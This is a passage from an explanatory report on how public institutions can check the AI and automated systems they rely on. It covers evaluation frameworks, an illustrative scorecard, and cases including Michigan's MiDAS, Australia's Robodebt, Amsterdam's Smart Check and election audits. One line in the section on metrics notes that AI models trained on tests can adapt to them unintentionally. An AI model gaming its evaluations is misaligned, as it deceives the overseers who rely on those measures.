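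The benefits agency can slow the loss by using its random sample for practice as well as measurement. If every investigator regularly examines some unflagged claims without seeing the scores, new recruits learn to recognise fraud without the system's help. The agency can also slip in a few old claims whose outcome it already knows, to check how much fraud its investigators still recognise, and use the results to correct its estimates.

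## How can assessability be measured and compared?

Surveys such as the one of American hospitals count the institutions that say they have tested their AI systems, but don't show which ones would notice a serious fault. Three frameworks from 2026 could support finer measures. One starts from democratic control, one from the evidence behind a decision, and one from the institution that has to use the system.

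### Delegation and seven characteristics

Sandri and Novelli apply principal-agent theory to public information, elections and public administration to compare the risks of AI across these domains and find where democratic control is most likely to fail. They take their criteria for judging a delegated task from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The last column below illustrates how these characteristics might apply to the benefits agency.

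| Characteristic | Roughly what NIST means | What the benefits agency would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system suits its intended use and keeps performing as required | How much fraud the score catches and misses |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | What happens to honest claimants while their payments stop |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected changes | Whether a fraudster can find entries that always get a low score |
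| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Which version and which official lay behind each stopped payment |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | Whether the supplier's reasons match the model's behaviour |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | What the supplier stores or infers about claimants |
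| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias, including bias without intent | Whether honest claimants in some groups lose payments more often |

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising, NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that nobody can be certified under the framework.

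The seven characteristics, like auditability, describe a system rather than the institution that relies on it. A fraud score may be fair to every group even if the agency using it has never checked. Measuring assessability therefore means asking whether the agency would find out if the score were unfair, and asking the equivalent question for each of the other characteristics.

Sandri and Novelli present their indicators for each domain as metrics for empirical research. Their abstract doesn't specify who would do the scoring or report any test of whether two assessors would agree. Comparisons between domains depend on where their boundaries lie. The earlier conference version of the paper listed "political competition" instead of elections, a category that would include party campaigns as well as vote counting. Sandri and Novelli also acknowledge that no current method settles how severe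 a harm is or how much risk is acceptable.

*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) takes a similar approach, combining five democratic principles with the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It also cautions that explaining a model's output doesn't establish how an intervention would affect democratic outcomes.

### Six properties of evidence

Srivastava and Sah measure the evidence an AI system produces. They define evaluability as a system's ability to generate, maintain and renew enough evidence for confident decisions about it, and divide this into six properties.

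Three of the properties concern whether the evidence exists. Observability means someone can see the outcomes that matter, which for the benefits agency include fraud in files the score didn't flag. Attributability means the agency can separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes, such as a new telephone line for tip-offs. Intervenability means the agency can alter the system or switch it off, to test what causes what and to respond to a failure.

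The other properties concern whether anyone should believe the evidence. Verifiability means that an independent party can inspect it and repeat the analysis. Calibration means that an organisation's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove correct, so claims made with 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 per cent of the time. Temporal validity means that the evidence still applies to the current system and current claims.

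Srivastava and Sah connect these properties to a decision with a simple rule. Take the decision *D* if

Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*(*D*)

where Conf(*D* | *E*) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* justifies the decision, and *τ*(*D*) is a threshold that the institution sets in advance. The threshold should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. They compare this confidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a verdict on the evidence and not a probability that the defendant did it.

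The director faces two such decisions. The first is whether to let the score keep stopping payments. This depends on harm, and Srivastava and Sah would set a high threshold for it. The second is whether to fund the score for another two years. This depends on benefit, measured against what the agency would have achieved without the score. A score can pass on harm and fail on benefit, so a single rating for "the evidence" would hide the reason for cancelling the contract.

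The evidence also ages. As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah let confidence decline exponentially:

Conf(*t*) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−*λt*)

Suppose the director's confidence starts at 0.9, the threshold is 0.7, and the decay rate *λ* is 0.05 a month. Confidence reaches the threshold after ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 0.05, or about five months, and the agency should test again by then. If *λ* is 0.01, the agency can wait about 25 months. The schedule depends on *λ*, which nobody has measured for a fraud score. Srivastava and Sah admit that real decay is often sudden, as it would be if a new kind of fraud appeared.

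Calibration is also difficult to measure, because an institution can learn whether "95 per cent sure" means 95 per cent only from many decisions that it later finds to be right or wrong. An agency with three AI systems may make half a dozen such decisions in ten years. It can check the fraud score's calibration against thousands of claims, but it can hardly check its own board's calibration.

Technical and product teams produce the evidence, risk managers and internal auditors verify it, and a board or committee sets the thresholds. Srivastava and Sah describe their framework as conceptual and say that nobody has validated it against the results of real decisions. They also don't specify how to combine the six properties, and they don't address suppliers or managers who manipulate the evidence.

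### Readiness of the institution

Legara and colleagues assess the institution that receives a system. Their framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness, has five dimensions, each with indicators that a project team can observe:

- **Operations:** a documented route to approval, someone with authority to say no, and an audit trail.
- **Data:** representative data and permission to collect and share them at the necessary scale.
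- **Human oversight:** qualified reviewers who can override the system, and somewhere to refer the people it flags.
- **Money:** a budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
- **Law:** a legal basis for using the data, and a way for people to challenge the result.

A team of technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer would make the assessment before a pilot and repeat it before each expansion. The team would classify the system as unready, or as ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or wider use, without giving it a numerical score.

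The two school tools show what such decisions involve. The tool that estimates children's body measurements had reached about a dozen schools, but wider use still depended on better data and on having staff schools could refer children to. The reading tool replaced an earlier project that failed because the data it needed didn't exist. Internal reviewers had several requirements before they would allow more than a limited pilot, including a comparison with the existing screening method, limits on who could see a child's risk score, and a plan for continuing the work when leaders changed.

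Only part of the framework concerns assessability. A school system could have its approvals, budget and referral staff in order and never measure how often the tool was wrong. But the framework does cover whether an agency can keep paying for testing, which the other two mostly leave out. An agency that can pay for testing only during the pilot will lose the ability to assess its system soon afterwards.

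Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions from the same two cases they use to illustrate them, so the cases can't show that the dimensions predict anything. They say that independent teams would first have to try the framework in other sectors and countries.

The missing tests wouldn't be hard to design. To test reliability, two teams could rate the same 50 agencies separately. Suppose each team rates 40 agencies as ready, and the teams give the same rating to 40 of the 50. Two teams that handed out the same number of passes at random would agree on 34, on average. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement, here (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. On that evidence, an agency's rating would depend rather heavily on which team rated it.

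To test whether the ratings predict how well agencies detect faults, researchers could plant a known fault in a trial copy of each agency's system, such as using a cheaper model to write a tenth of the summaries. They would then record which agencies noticed and how soon. If highly rated agencies did no better than the others, the ratings would mostly be measuring paperwork.

### A scorecard for the benefits agency

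An agency can use simpler measures in the meantime. The scorecard below lists something to count for each of the director's five conditions. Access has two rows because past records and future changes are separate problems. The figures are invented.

| Condition | What to count | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome evidence | Unflagged claims checked at random in the past year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
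| Access to records | Days to obtain complete logs for any past month | 10 or fewer | 6 |
| Access to changes | Days of notice before any change to the live system | 30 | 30 |
| Capacity | Employees who have rerun last year's test without the supplier's help | 2 | 3 |
| Independence | Testers who report to someone with no part in the purchase | All | All |
| Authority | Days from a decision to suspend the score until payments stop depending on it | 5 or fewer | About 425, because the ministry requires the score until the contract ends |

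The minimums should depend on the decision being made. In the earlier example with 100,000 claims, a sample of 1,000 was enough to refute a supplier's promise to catch 90 per cent of fraud. It wasn't enough to confirm a promise to catch at least 50 per cent, because the true share might have been 45 per cent. To confirm that promise, the agency would need something like the larger sample of 7,600 claims.

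The measure of capacity is the number of people who have repeated the test, because a statistician on staff may be busy with other work or unable to read the logs. The hospital survey would also be better if it counted completed checks, by asking how many patients each hospital had checked and when.

If the agency scores its summarising tool in the same way, it should sample the summaries before caseworkers correct them. Suppose the tool omits a decisive fact in 4 per cent of summaries and caseworkers correct three-quarters of these, leaving the fault in 1 per cent of finished files. If the tool's rate doubles to 8 per cent and caseworkers respond by correcting seven-eighths, the fault still appears in 1 per cent of finished files. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends calculating the success rate of uncorrected outputs separately, so that corrections can't mask the quality of the system.

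Several rows count days because a correct judgement can come too late to be useful. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of control over the most advanced AI, argues that authority, information, independence and accountability stop providing real control once the chance to change course has passed. The fraud score normally stops payments to about 73 honest claimants a week. If a bad update doubled that number, an agency that needs 6 days to get the logs, 10 to rerun the test and 5 to suspend the score would stop payments to about 220 extra people after first suspecting a problem. The agency in the table would stop payments to more than 4,400 extra people if the update came now.

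### Can one strong condition make up for a weak one?

The agency in the table meets five of the six minimums, or 83 per cent. A hypothetical second agency gets about 80 per cent of the way to each minimum. Its sample is a little small, its logs come a little late, and it needs six days to suspend the score. An average ranks the first agency higher, even though the first agency has to keep using a system it may know is bad. Taking each agency's lowest score instead gives the first nearly zero and the second about 80 per cent.

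*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that benchmarks and voluntary audits generate information but give nobody the authority to refuse a system. It proposes combining technical, ethical and legal signals into a single score that serves as a licence to deploy. Somebody does have to decide whether a system can be deployed, but a licensing body can do that by requiring a minimum on each condition, so that a large sample can't make up for a missing right to suspend the system.

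Most of these frameworks tend to treat the weakest condition as the limit on the whole. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", though it adds that all seven rarely apply in every setting. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, also sets out necessary conditions, along six dimensions of governance. Srivastava and Sah argue that a property below the level a decision requires limits the whole, however strong the other five are. Their formula is less strict than this, because it requires only that evaluability never fall when one of the six properties improves, which is also true of an ordinary average.

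Taking the lowest score isn't quite right either, because an institution can sometimes replace a missing condition. One can test this by removing each row of the scorecard in turn:

- Without the random sample, the director can't estimate how much fraud the score misses. More staff or better logs don't help unless they lead somebody to open unflagged files.
- Without the supplier's logs, the agency can keep its own record of every claim it sends and every score it receives. It loses the version number.
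- Without notice of changes, it can resubmit stored claims every month and look for different scores.
- Without its own analysts, it can hire some, at a price and with less knowledge of the files.
- Without independent testers, it can have a second team re-examine some of the claims. If it does nothing, the numbers may be right, but outsiders have little reason to believe them.
- Without the power to suspend, the director can still judge the score and use the findings to argue with the ministry or decline to renew. But claimants go on losing payments until then.

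Without the sample, then, the agency can't make the judgement, and without the power, it can't act on it in time. The other gaps make assessment more expensive or less certain. Legara and colleagues similarly distinguish between deficits that should block deployment, those that should limit it to a pilot, and those that a team need only monitor. If the ministry won't give the agency power to suspend the score, it might at least let the agency keep paying claimants while investigating.

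Time measured in days is an exception because it adds up across steps. An agency that gets its logs four days late can make up for it by running the test four days faster, so it makes sense to total or average the days, as long as every step has an end.

This is a reason to publish every row when comparing institutions. A legislature could then learn that 30 of its 40 agencies can't suspend their systems, which one new statute might fix. An average score of 71 out of 100 wouldn't show it what to fix. The legislature would also have to check who set the minimums, since an agency that sets its own can pass by setting them low.

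### When the scorecard becomes the target

Publishing the rows gives agencies and suppliers a reason to improve them with the least effort. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) starts from Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are assessed begin to work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. Its example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over.

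Every row of the scorecard can be gamed in a similar way. The agency can fill its sample with short, simple claims. The supplier can deliver logs in six days without the version numbers, or send so many notices about trivial changes that nobody reads them. Three employees can rerun the test by pressing a button that the supplier built. A ministry can authorize directors to suspend the system when none of them would dare to do so.

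Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, because improving one often worsens another. New York's hiring law uses only one, the impact ratio. A tool that chose applicants at random would have an almost perfect impact ratio but be worthless to the employer, which a measure of accuracy would reveal.

The agency could pair its own measures in the same way. A computer can draw the random sample, and the old claims that test the investigators' skill can also show whether they are looking properly. The agency could pair the number of days for the logs with the share of past scores it can reproduce from them. To test its power to suspend the score, it could switch the score off every year for a random tenth of new claims and use the old method on those. It would learn whether it can still do this and get a new comparison of the two methods.

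The metrics themselves also need checking. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble telescope, which went into orbit in 1990 with a faulty mirror because the instruments used to verify its shape were also faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. An agency whose investigators have lost the skill to recognise fraud has the same problem. Gasser and colleagues therefore want independent reviews of the metrics, and sunset clauses under which a metric expires unless someone shows that it still works. As a modest further safeguard, NIST's playbook for its framework suggests that organisations record why they chose their metrics and which others they considered. A later reviewer can then see whether the agency dropped an awkward one.

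They go further and argue that oversight should specify procedures, such as who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, rather than set outcomes in advance. This is harder to accept, because if an agency can revise its measures whenever they prove inadequate, a manager who dislikes a result can call the measure inadequate. Setting a threshold before the evidence arrives, as Srivastava and Sah demand, protects against that. The agency can reconcile the two approaches by keeping its minimums fixed for the length of a contract and letting them expire at renewal, with an outside reviewer approving the new ones.

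Their argument is also strongest for AI models, because developers train models on the tests and the models can adapt to them without anyone intending it. The scorecard measures institutions, where people have to do the gaming, and they do it more slowly and leave records such as emails. This makes gaming more manageable, but it is not rare, as the auditors in Gujarat showed.

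## What happened when agencies could, and could not, check their systems?

The scorecard's figures are invented, but several real agencies left records of what they knew about a system and when. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia wrongly accused very large numbers of people. Public bodies in Amsterdam and London tested a tool before they relied on it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

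Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it ordered the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. After going live in October 2013, MiDAS searched for suspicious claims, decided who had committed fraud, sent out the notices and started collecting the money.

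MiDAS followed fixed rules. It made a finding of fraud if a claimant didn't return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 federal appeal ruling. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the system went through claims as old as 2007 and often wrote to addresses that people had left years before. A claimant could therefore be found to have committed fraud because they had moved. Anyone who didn't protest within 30 days had to repay the benefits with interest and a 400 per cent penalty.

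The evidence that reached the agency's leaders was mostly about money. Kohl reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that officials were still saying in August 2015 that the system saved money and rooted out fraud. But the fund's growth did not show whether the people who paid into it had committed fraud, because payments from innocent people increased it just as much.

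There were other signs of trouble. According to the pre-trial ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear which of two directors received it. He and the head of the modernisation project had also looked into a complaint that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it didn't. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, received updates on the project every week or two and testified that she knew of no problems with it. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17 (2016).

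People outside the agency did much to expose the fault. A legal advocacy group, the Sugar Law Center, sued in April 2015, and its lead lawyer complained in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) that the notices didn't explain where the supposed discrepancy came from. The agency's director turned off the automatic fraud decisions that August, 22 months after the launch. She testified that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often. In a remark Kohl quotes, the supplier gave a different account, saying the state asked about turning the feature off only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue.

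An error rate became public within months. In August 2015 the agency also pulled back roughly 8,500 fraud cases from the court system that hears unemployment disputes. That autumn, after the agency had reviewed most of them, a spokesperson told a local TV station that only 8 per cent were fraud, according to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*. In December 2016 Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a similar result from a larger review, with 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong. The agency reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). Many later accounts, including Kohl's, apply the 93 per cent figure to all of the roughly 60,000 findings, which overstates the number that were wrong. The agency finished its review in August 2017. It had reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195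 findings that the computer made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together that is about 70 per cent.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat, so MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. The rate may have been lower for investigated cases because investigators caught errors, or because they received a different kind of case. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions. And since the review covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, it couldn't measure how much fraud the system missed.

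Still, Michigan's 85 per cent error rate isn't much worse than that of the hypothetical benefits agency, where 76 per cent of flagged claimants are honest. The difference is that Michigan delegated the decision itself to its system, while at the hypothetical agency a flag only opens a file for an investigator to decide.

A fault this large would have taken very little work to find. If the agency had re-examined 30 automatic findings at random in early 2014 and reversed 26 of them, the exact 95 per cent interval for the error rate would have run from about 69 to 96 per cent. At four hours a file, the review would have taken one person three weeks. Appeals were a poor substitute, because they resolved only 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7 per cent.

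The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Carr describes seized tax refunds, repossessed cars, foreclosures and bankruptcies. After its review, the state set out to refund $20.8 million. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants. By then the state had hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS, under a contract that Bridge Michigan valued at $78 million.

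### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Part of Michigan's trouble came from averaging people's quarterly wages. About halfway through the review of cases that had involved staff, the State of Michigan (2017) reported that 72 per cent of the reversals concerned wages averaged this way, some of which people had earned in weeks when they weren't claiming. Australia based a national scheme on the same faulty averaging.

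The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, started in 2015. It took a person's annual income from tax office data, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system issued a debt notice. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. The system averages her income to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

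Robodebt used a fixed averaging rule rather than machine learning, and anyone who had held a temporary job could understand what was wrong with it. Auditing the code or explaining individual scores would not have added much.

The government also had evidence from the start. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals later ruled against debts based on averaging. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging, according to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, quoted in the Canberra Times. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so few outsiders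 knew what the tribunal had decided or how often.

Some officials hadn't looked at the relevant legal documents. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the Commission she hadn't read the key ruling or the 2014 legal advice. She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than one a week. The staff had other duties, but they only needed to pick out the rulings that questioned the method.

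The legal scholar Terry Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts. For a statistical model that would be a serious gap, because a few errors among the people who appeal are weak evidence about everyone else. But a fixed rule applies the same method to everyone, so if the law doesn't allow an agency to prove a debt by averaging, a single well-reasoned ruling casts doubt on every debt that rests on the average alone.

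Victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers raised concerns about Robodebt for almost five years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and that the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

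### Amsterdam tests a fairer model

The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted to avoid a similar scandal, so it set out to build a welfare model that would be accurate and fair. The fullest account of this effort is a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

The model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and picked out some for closer review. Caseworkers had been doing this by judgement. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council objected to the whole project.

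The model didn't use nationality as an input, but when the city tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers gave the training cases different weights to correct this, and the gap on the test data shrank. The city then ran the corrected model on about 1,600 live applications in 2023, alongside its caseworkers.

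The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city stopped the project late that year, after spending roughly half a million euros. The people who had built and commissioned the model found the fault themselves, within months of first using it on real applicants.

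A pilot of this size can't measure bias precisely because few applicants in any one group are wrongly flagged, so part of the reversal may have been due to chance. The city didn't need to resolve this to make its decision, because the system performed no better than the staff it was meant to help and so offered little benefit to justify the risk. The city could see this only because it had kept the caseworkers' choices as a comparison.

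### A government department tries Copilot

The UK's Department for Business and Trade had less at stake when it assessed whether an office assistant was worth its licence fee. From October to December 2024 it gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI tool that drafts, summarises and analyses inside ordinary office programs. Most had volunteered. The department's evaluation, published in 2025, combined usage data with interviews and diaries in which staff estimated the time they saved. Evaluators also watched some people do set tasks with the tool and compared them with others who did them without it.

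Seventy-two per cent of staff were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but results in the observed tasks were mixed. People with the tool summarised reports faster and better than people without it. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Staff had recorded time savings for data analysis in the diaries, so they were evidently wrong about at least some of the time they thought they had saved.

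The Government Digital Service ran a larger trial with 20,000 civil servants and reported savings of 26 minutes a day, but it based that figure on users' own estimates. The smaller study is better evidence of whether such estimates can be trusted, although few people did the observed tasks and the volunteers were probably keener than their colleagues.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. It said productivity hadn't been a main aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. After the three-month trial, it knew which tasks the tool seemed to help with, but not what the licences were worth to the department as a whole.

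### Which condition was missing?

The table compares the four cases on the director's five conditions.

| Condition | MiDAS | Robodebt | Smart Check | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome evidence | No systematic check of the findings until after the shut-off | Legal advice and tribunal rulings, which officials rejected or didn't read | Tests on past cases and a live comparison with caseworkers | Observed tasks, but little on productivity |
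| Access | The agency set the rules itself | Complete | Complete | Outputs and usage data from a supplier's product |
| Capacity | Reduced by layoffs, but enough to review 62,784 cases later | Lawyers and 400 appeals staff | In-house developers and outside experts | In-house evaluators |
| Independence | Weak: penalties went into the state's own fund | Weak: the departments judged their own scheme | Partial: the city tested its own model but invited criticism | Partial: the department tested a product it hadn't made |
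| Authority | Present, and used after 22 months | Present, but unused until a court ruled | Present, and used after the pilot | Present |

A lack of access or authority doesn't explain the failures. Both benefit agencies could have read every rule in their systems, and either government could have stopped using its system at any time. The Department for Business and Trade managed to evaluate a product whose inner workings it couldn't see.

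Michigan lacked outcome evidence, probably because nobody with influence had a reason to collect it. The agency had laid off many of its staff in favour of the software, according to Kohl. But it later found enough people to review more than 60,000 cases by hand, so it could always have checked 30 files.

In Australia the missing condition was independence. The departments had advice and rulings on whether the method was lawful, but the people running the scheme decided what to do with them. The departments also lacked outcome evidence, because nobody had measured how many debts were wrong, but an error rate isn't needed to establish that a method is unlawful.

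Better assessment might have helped in Michigan, even though leaders there didn't want the answer. The director switched off the automatic decisions when staff told her that these decisions were finding too much fraud, which suggests that the same news a year earlier could have had some effect. But Geskey's advice changed nothing. In September 2015 a US Labor Department official also told the agency that federal rules don't allow software to make fraud findings, and the director wrote back to dispute this even though the feature was already off.

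In Australia, more knowledge inside the departments would probably have changed little. But the Commission noted that the lack of appeals "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. If publicity would have been so damaging, the same rulings could have had much more effect if a newspaper or a parliamentary committee had seen them. Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations follow this logic. One would create a system for bringing important tribunal cases to a department's attention, and another would have the tribunal publish significant social security decisions.

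The timing of the test also mattered. Amsterdam ran its test while it could still stop easily, before managers had let caseworkers go or budgeted for the savings. The two school tools that Legara and colleagues describe had to go through a similar internal process, with documentation, an impact assessment and formal authorisation required before any wider rollout. An agency that waits until a system is bringing in $69 million has to find the fault and also be willing to give up the money.

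### Why these cases and not others?

Four cases can't establish that assessment prevents disasters. The two that went wrong differ from the two that went well in much more than the five conditions. MiDAS and Robodebt operated on whole populations and took money from people, whereas Smart Check never got beyond a pilot and Copilot wrote summaries. Amsterdam was also influenced by a national scandal, and the caution that led it to test the model may also be why it stopped.

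These cases are also known for particular reasons. MiDAS and Robodebt became famous because they hurt tens or hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom found lawyers. Amsterdam's project is well documented because the city gave reporters unusual access, and the Copilot study because the department published it. A system that wrongly refuses 200 people a year may never attract a lawsuit, and an agency that checks its software, finds it sound and keeps using it gives reporters nothing to cover. As with the claimants' unopened files, the agencies missing from the record make it impossible to tell from these cases how common either outcome is.

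These cases can refute general claims, because one good counterexample is enough. Robodebt shows that a system can be simple enough for everyone to understand and still not be under control. MiDAS shows that for almost two years an agency can be wrong about most of the people it accuses while its own figures look excellent. Amsterdam shows that a model corrected for fairness can pass on old data and fail on new applicants.

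To learn how often agencies detect faults in their AI systems, researchers would need to choose systems before knowing how they turned out. The Dutch audit office's list of 433 government AI systems would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could pick 40 at random, including abandoned ones, and reconstruct for each what the organisation knew, who told it and what it did next.

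## How can AI used in elections be checked?

It can take years to reconstruct what a public body knew about its software. An election has to produce, within weeks, a result that the losing side can accept, and the officials who run it may work for people on the ballot. Germany's constitutional court therefore set a stricter standard for elections than anything required of the benefits agency so far.

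In the 2005 federal election, about two million Germans voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines kept the votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using them was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

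The state's national metrology institute had examined sample machines, the interior ministry had approved them, and the manufacturer had sealed the chips that held the software. The court held that none of this could replace a check by citizens. The ministry had refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets, and the court left open whether it should have released them. Publishing them would hardly have met the court's standard anyway, since few voters can evaluate a software test.

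Large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one software fault can affect every machine that runs the program. A printout of the totals doesn't help much, because it shows only that the machine recorded as many votes as there were voters. The court therefore required a record of each vote that the voter can check and that is kept outside the electronic memory. It suggested machines that print a paper record and scanners that read hand-marked ballots. It let the 2005 result stand, because there was no sign that the machines had miscounted.

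Citizens can reasonably rely on someone competent and impartial to check most systems. The court did not accept this for elections, because elections are how citizens authorise the institutions that would check on their behalf.

### Checking the result without opening the software

American computer scientists proposed a similar remedy from an engineering perspective. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a system as software-independent if no software error can change a result undetectably. *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) tests for this with a thought experiment in which an attacker can secretly replace every program in the system. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

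A paperless touchscreen fails this test, but a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can recount the ballots. Rivest calls such a system strongly software-independent, since officials can also correct the result without holding a new election. With a weakly software-independent system, officials can detect that something went wrong but can't recover the right result.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He does not accept election-day tests as a substitute for verifying the results, because a malicious program might detect them. He also does not accept proof that a machine runs the certified software, because that software may contain errors.

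Paper ballots make a check possible, but somebody still has to carry it out. A risk-limiting audit does this by examining randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until people have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a simple version, called ballot polling, with a risk limit of 10 per cent. If the reported winner has 60 per cent of the vote, it works as follows:

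1. The auditors subtract a small safety allowance from the winner's share, say one point, which leaves 59 per cent. They start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a paper ballot at random and read it.
3. If it shows a vote for the winner, they multiply the score by 2 × 0.59, or 1.18. If it shows a vote for anyone else, they multiply by 2 × 0.41, or 0.82. A ballot without a valid vote changes nothing.
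4. If the score rises above 9.9, they stop and confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand. Otherwise they draw again.

If the election were really a tie, the two multipliers would be equally likely and would average 1, so the score would have little chance of reaching 9.9. If the winner really has 60 per cent, the audit should take about 120 ballots.

The sample size follows from the same arithmetic. Let *m* be the winner's margin as a share of the vote and α the risk limit. Without the safety allowance, each ballot multiplies the score by 1 + *m* or 1 − *m*. If the reported margin is right, the logarithm of the score grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average, and it has to reach ln(1/α). This gives the approximation in Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*:

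*n* ≈ 2 ln(1/α) ÷ *m*²

With a risk limit of 5 per cent, a 10-point margin requires checking about 600 ballots and a 1-point margin about 60,000. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark calculated that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there at a 10 per cent risk limit.

Auditors can check a close race with fewer ballots if the scanner reports how it read each one, because they can compare that reading with the paper ballot. If they find no errors, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets them stop after about 4.8 ÷ *m* ballots at a 10 per cent risk limit, or 480 for a 1-point margin (*m* = 0.01). *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) reports that many officials prefer comparison audits because of the cost of ballot polling when the margin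 is below 1 point.

It is debatable whether such an audit would satisfy the German court. Citizens can watch officials roll dice, draw ballots and read them aloud, and can do the multiplication by hand. But they have to accept some probability theory to be convinced by 600 ballots out of millions. A full hand count requires less mathematical knowledge, and it remains possible because the ballots are on paper.

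### When the paper can't be trusted

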